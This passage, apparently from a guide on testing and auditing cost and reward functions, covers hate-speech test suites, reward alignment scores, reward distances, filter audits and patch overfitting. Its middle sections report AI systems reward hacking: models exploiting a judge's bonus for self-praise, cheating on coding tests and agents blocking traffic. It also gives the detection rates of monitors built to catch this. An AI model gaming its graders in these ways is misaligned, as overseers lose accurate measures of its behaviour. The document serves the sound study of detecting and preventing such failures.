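*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test suite built on this principle for software that detects hate speech. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and wrote 29 tests. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, such as threats and misspelt insults. The other 11 use harmless sentences, each made by changing a hateful one as little as possible, so "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Five annotators labelled every sentence, and the researchers dropped those with disputed labels, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

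The table shows the percentage of sentences that three detectors classified correctly. Two of them, Perspective API and SiftNinja, were commercial products. The third, BERT, is an early language model that the researchers trained on labelled tweets.

| Sentences | Perspective API | SiftNinja | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 89.5 | 9.0 | 75.5 |
| All harmless sentences | 48.2 | 86.6 | 36.0 |
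| Harmless swearing | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 3.8 | 96.2 | 12.8 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 15.6 | 79.8 | 26.6 |
| Slurs that a group has reclaimed | 28.4 | 18.5 | 39.5 |

Perspective API could classify harmless swearing correctly, but it marked nearly all the negated sentences as hateful. SiftNinja's good results on harmless sentences are weak evidence of its accuracy, because it marked almost every sentence as harmless. A single overall score would have hidden most of these patterns. BERT classified 63% of all the sentences correctly, while marking every sentence as hateful would have been correct for 69%.

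These results are from December 2020 and January 2021, so they are weak evidence about current products, but the design is still useful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the design to ten languages but dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness. Their suite is made up of obvious pairs, so it can't settle ambiguous cases. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and they also left out anything that depends on the rest of a conversation.

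### Turning pairs into a score

With dozens of pairs and several candidate functions, a designer needs a summary. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of runs, the reward function ranks the same runs by total reward, and the coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

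Here $P$ is the number of pairs of runs that the cost function and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the function's ranking, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. For a cost function, the run with the lower total ranks higher.

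In their example, a successful drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, averages 4 points. The function therefore ranks this gamble above the parked car, while most people would prefer to stay parked. The function's ranking matches human preferences on five of the six pairs and differs on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

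Without the gamble, the three remaining items would be in the right order and the coefficient would be 1. The coefficient therefore depends on which runs the designer includes, and Muslimani and colleagues recommend including runs that differ widely in behaviour. It also counts every pair equally, so ranking a fatal crash above a parked car lowers it no more than ranking a slightly jerky ride above a smooth one.

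In a test of the coefficient, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water on a small grid. They picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's true score, which a designer would not normally have.

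A follow-up used a harder task and human judgements, which one of the researchers made by comparing pairs of runs. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Landers trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time when they had not. Both figures are imprecise because each group had only five or six people. The researchers supplied the eight features and assumed that they were enough to describe the task, so the study shows that the coefficient helps people set weights, but not whether it helps them notice a missing harm.

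### Distances between cost functions

Another way to check a function without training is to compare it with one that the designer already trusts. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC for this purpose. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert both functions to a standard form. This removes differences that don't change which policy is best, such as a bonus for reaching a good position that the agent pays back on leaving it.
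2. Sample many transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The distance is 0 when two functions are equivalent and 1 when they are exact opposites. *STARC* (2023) sets out a general framework for such distances and describes an equivalent calculation, which standardises both functions, scales them to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

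In the experiments on EPIC, a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well policies trained on it would perform, even in new environments. But EPIC only measures how similar two reward functions are, so the distance can be small even when both are wrong, for example because neither penalizes breaking a vase.

In some cases, a trusted reference exists. A simulator may have an exact cost that is slow to compute, and the designer may want to know how well a faster version based on camera images reproduces it. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly compared a reward computed from images with a known reward for reaching a goal.

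The distance also depends on which transitions are sampled. Suppose two standardised functions are identical except that one adds a penalty for a broken vase, ten times the function's usual variation. If vases break in one sampled transition out of 10,000, the correlation is about 0.995 and the distance only 0.05. An optimiser that scores better by breaking vases would break them far more often than that.

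### A second measure during training

Once a model is being trained to minimize the specified cost, a fall in that cost no longer shows that harm has fallen. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes this problem in chatbots. The usual charts can show the reward rising and the model staying within its permitted distance of the original while the answers get worse. Only an evaluation outside the training loop reveals the decline.

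An experiment with flaws planted in the scoring shows what such an evaluation can detect. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on scores from a judge, which was another language model. They added 0.5 points whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as praising itself, and also tracked the judge's score without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus. The training score then kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The two scores began to diverge between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run.

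Some models performed worse after training than before it. On a medical benchmark, one model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with the bonus.

The clean score came from the same kind of judge, so it would not have revealed that judge's flaws. A good second measure makes different mistakes from the first. In programming tasks, developers can keep some tests hidden from the model and look for solutions that pass only the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that models sometimes cheat and still fail the visible tests, so checking only the passing solutions misses those attempts.

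People can also look for harms by watching video, but some harms aren't visible. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two raters judged whether simulated robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for patient-care tasks, where contact force matters. In one run, a robot scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg, which a force sensor would have detected immediately. The robot still earned at least 75% of the task's standard reward.

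### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Designers might hope to predict problems by observing weaker systems first. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine flawed reward functions in four simulated environments. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each flawed reward and measured the networks' performance with a separate true reward.

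| Environment | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, smaller networks let the controlled car merge onto the motorway, but networks past a certain size blocked the ramp, as also happened in the traffic experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. The smaller networks' scores showed no sign of this change, so a designer extrapolating from them would have expected the larger networks to be fine.

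Besides size, longer training and finer control over actions raised or maintained the flawed reward while the true reward fell. In most cases the two rewards were still positively correlated after training, so a positive correlation is not enough to show that a reward function is sound.

Some of these "true" rewards are debatable. For the diabetic patient, the flawed reward measured medical risk and the true one measured the cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who can't afford the treatment, but another patient might well prefer the lower risk.

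### How well detectors work

If the true reward is unavailable, software can look for suspicious behaviour instead. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that flag problematic policies by how far their actions differ from those of a trusted policy. They report the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. Across five tasks, the results ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Comparing actions can also miss a dangerous change, as in the glucose example from Laidlaw and colleagues.

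Detectors have improved since then, mostly by using language models to read what an agent did.

- Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and tested them in 15 environments. They caught 81.7% of the runs that experts had marked as reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. At least two of the six need the true reward, so they automate the comparison with a second measure and can't replace it.
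- Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested language models on 517 programming runs. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it could compare several side by side. (The score combines missed hacks and false alarms.)
- Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six inexpensive models on about 5,000 examples from six datasets. The best had an AUROC of 96%. On long runs in which an agent used tools, however, the four strongest models with complete results caught a much smaller share of hacks, by 25 to 28 percentage points. Those datasets also differed from the others in other ways, so length and tool use may not be the whole reason.

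One of the better detectors in *RH-Detect*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean examples. If one run in 1,000 contained a hack, the detector would raise about 22 false alarms for every hack.

A detector can also examine a whole training run. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the logs, compares early answers with late ones and looks for the step at which a shortcut became established. It had access to the training score but not the clean score. It identified all six planted failures, usually within 20 steps, while two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three. The comparison included only runs with a failure, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

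Earlier warning may be possible. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured how well a model in training could tell correct programs from incorrect ones that would still pass the tests. This ability grew before the model began to cheat regularly, and it predicted how soon and how badly the model would cheat.

### Two audits after deployment

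Once a system is in use, random samples of its behaviour can show how often its cost function is wrong. This needs two samples, one of behaviour the function allowed, to find missed harms, and one of behaviour it blocked, to find false alarms.

Suppose a filter passes a million texts a month. Reviewers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no harm. If a share $p$ of the passed texts were harmful, the chance of finding none would be

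$$(1-p)^{3000}.$$

This chance drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The reviewers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.1% of the passed texts are harmful. In a million passed texts, that still allows up to about 1,000 harmful ones.

If reviewers find no harmful texts in a sample of $n$, the upper bound on the share of harmful texts is about $3/n$. To show that fewer than one text in a million is harmful, they would need to read 3 million and find none. In a sample of 3,000, finding one harmful text raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If reviewers recognise only 70% of harmful texts, finding none in 3,000 supports a bound of about 0.14%.

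Estimating how many harmful texts the filter passed requires sampling texts that scored well below the threshold as well as those just below it, where mistakes are likely. Suppose 50,000 of the million passed texts scored just below the threshold, and reviewers read 1,500 of these and 1,500 of the rest. They find 15 harmful texts in the first sample and none in the second. The borderline group then contains about 500 harmful texts, but the other 950,000 could still contain up to 1,900 that the filter scored as clearly safe.

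The audit of blocked behaviour usually needs fewer samples, because false alarms tend to make up a large share of what a filter blocks. If a filter blocked 10,000 texts and 300 of a random sample of 400 are harmless, then about 75% of the blocks, or roughly 7,500 texts, were mistakes, give or take 4 percentage points. For a chatbot, the sample should include its refusals.

When a cost function blocks a machine's action, reviewers can't observe the result, so they have to judge or simulate what the action would have done. This is harder when the cost was part of training. A car that has learned never to mount the kerb leaves no record of the times it should have done so to let an ambulance pass, so the designer has to stage the situation and see what the car does.

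Neither audit measures severity. A thousand missed insults and a thousand missed instructions for making a poison give the same rate.

### Searching for rare failures

Random sampling would need about 30 million runs to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that happens once in 10 million runs. A targeted search can find it much sooner by choosing situations in which the cost function is likely to be wrong.

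*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for this gap in simulated driving. Its method searches for the road scenes that are most informative about whether the reward is right, and the designer then corrects the reward for those scenes. In the experiments, a program that knew the true reward took the designer's role. The method produced better rewards than choosing scenes at random or choosing the ones that looked hardest. In one of the useful scenes, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

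If there is a second measure of harm, such as force readings from a simulator, an optimiser can search directly for runs where the specified cost is low but the second measure is high.

A designer can't tell how often failures happen from the number a search finds. The search may find 200 crashes at the same odd junction, or find none because it didn't cover the situations that cause them. To estimate a rate, the designer also needs to know how often each situation occurs in real use. If a car always fails when a pedestrian falls in front of it from the next lane, the rate of that failure is the rate of such falls, which the designer has to get from traffic data.

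### A wrong cost or a badly trained policy

After a failure, the designer needs to know what to fix. A simple test is to take the harmful run, change it just enough to remove the harm, and score both versions.

Suppose a delivery robot cuts a corner and hits someone's foot. In the corrected run it takes a wider turn, which adds four steps and lowers its reward from 96 to 92. The score is the reward minus the weight times the cost.

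| Cost of the harmful run | Cost of the corrected run | Weight | Score of the harmful run | Score of the corrected run | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 92 | The cost, which misses the harm |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 93 | 92 | The weight, which is too low |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 86 | 92 | The training, which did not find the better run |

If training adjusts the weight automatically, a weight that settles too low means the cost limit is too loose. The test also assumes the robot can perform the corrected run. If the robot can't turn as sharply as that run requires, the corrected run should show it slowing down earlier instead.

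Hand-written policies can also help test a reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that simulated humanoids with high scores for walking and crawling were flailing about. To rule out a quirk of training, the paper compared them with two simple hand-written policies, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much reward as the trained humanoids. Since the hand-written policies involved no training, the reward function had to be at fault.

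### How patches overfit

Developers are tempted to patch each failure as it appears. If users complain that a filter blocks questions about how to kill a process, a developer might exempt the phrase "kill a process". The filter would then let through a question about how to kill a process server, a person who delivers court papers, because the exemption matches the phrase and doesn't distinguish a program from a person.

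In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts design reward functions by trial and error and found that the experts overfitted them. In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues confirmed that a reward function can be tuned to one learning algorithm and its settings and work less well with others. Knox and colleagues found that trial and error is also common in driving research.

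The experts also tended to judge each step separately, although the agent maximises the total reward. For example, a robot might earn 1 point for every step it spends near the goal and 50 points for finishing, which ends the run. The 1-point bonus looks sensible for any single step, but the robot earns more by waiting beside the goal for 100 steps than by finishing right away. Comparing whole runs exposes this mistake.

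Patching a learned cost carries a similar risk. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training examples like the ones a detector got wrong, but caution that these may introduce new biases. For example, a detector trained to treat quoted insults as harmless may also learn to pass any insult in quotation marks.

Designers usually guard against overfitting by holding some cases back. After each patch, the designer reruns every old pair to check that nothing else has broken, then tries pairs that played no part in the patch, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen it. If the cost function ranks 100 out of 100 new pairs correctly, it probably gets fewer than 3% of similar pairs wrong. Once a failed pair has guided a patch, it no longer counts as new, and the designer needs to replace it.
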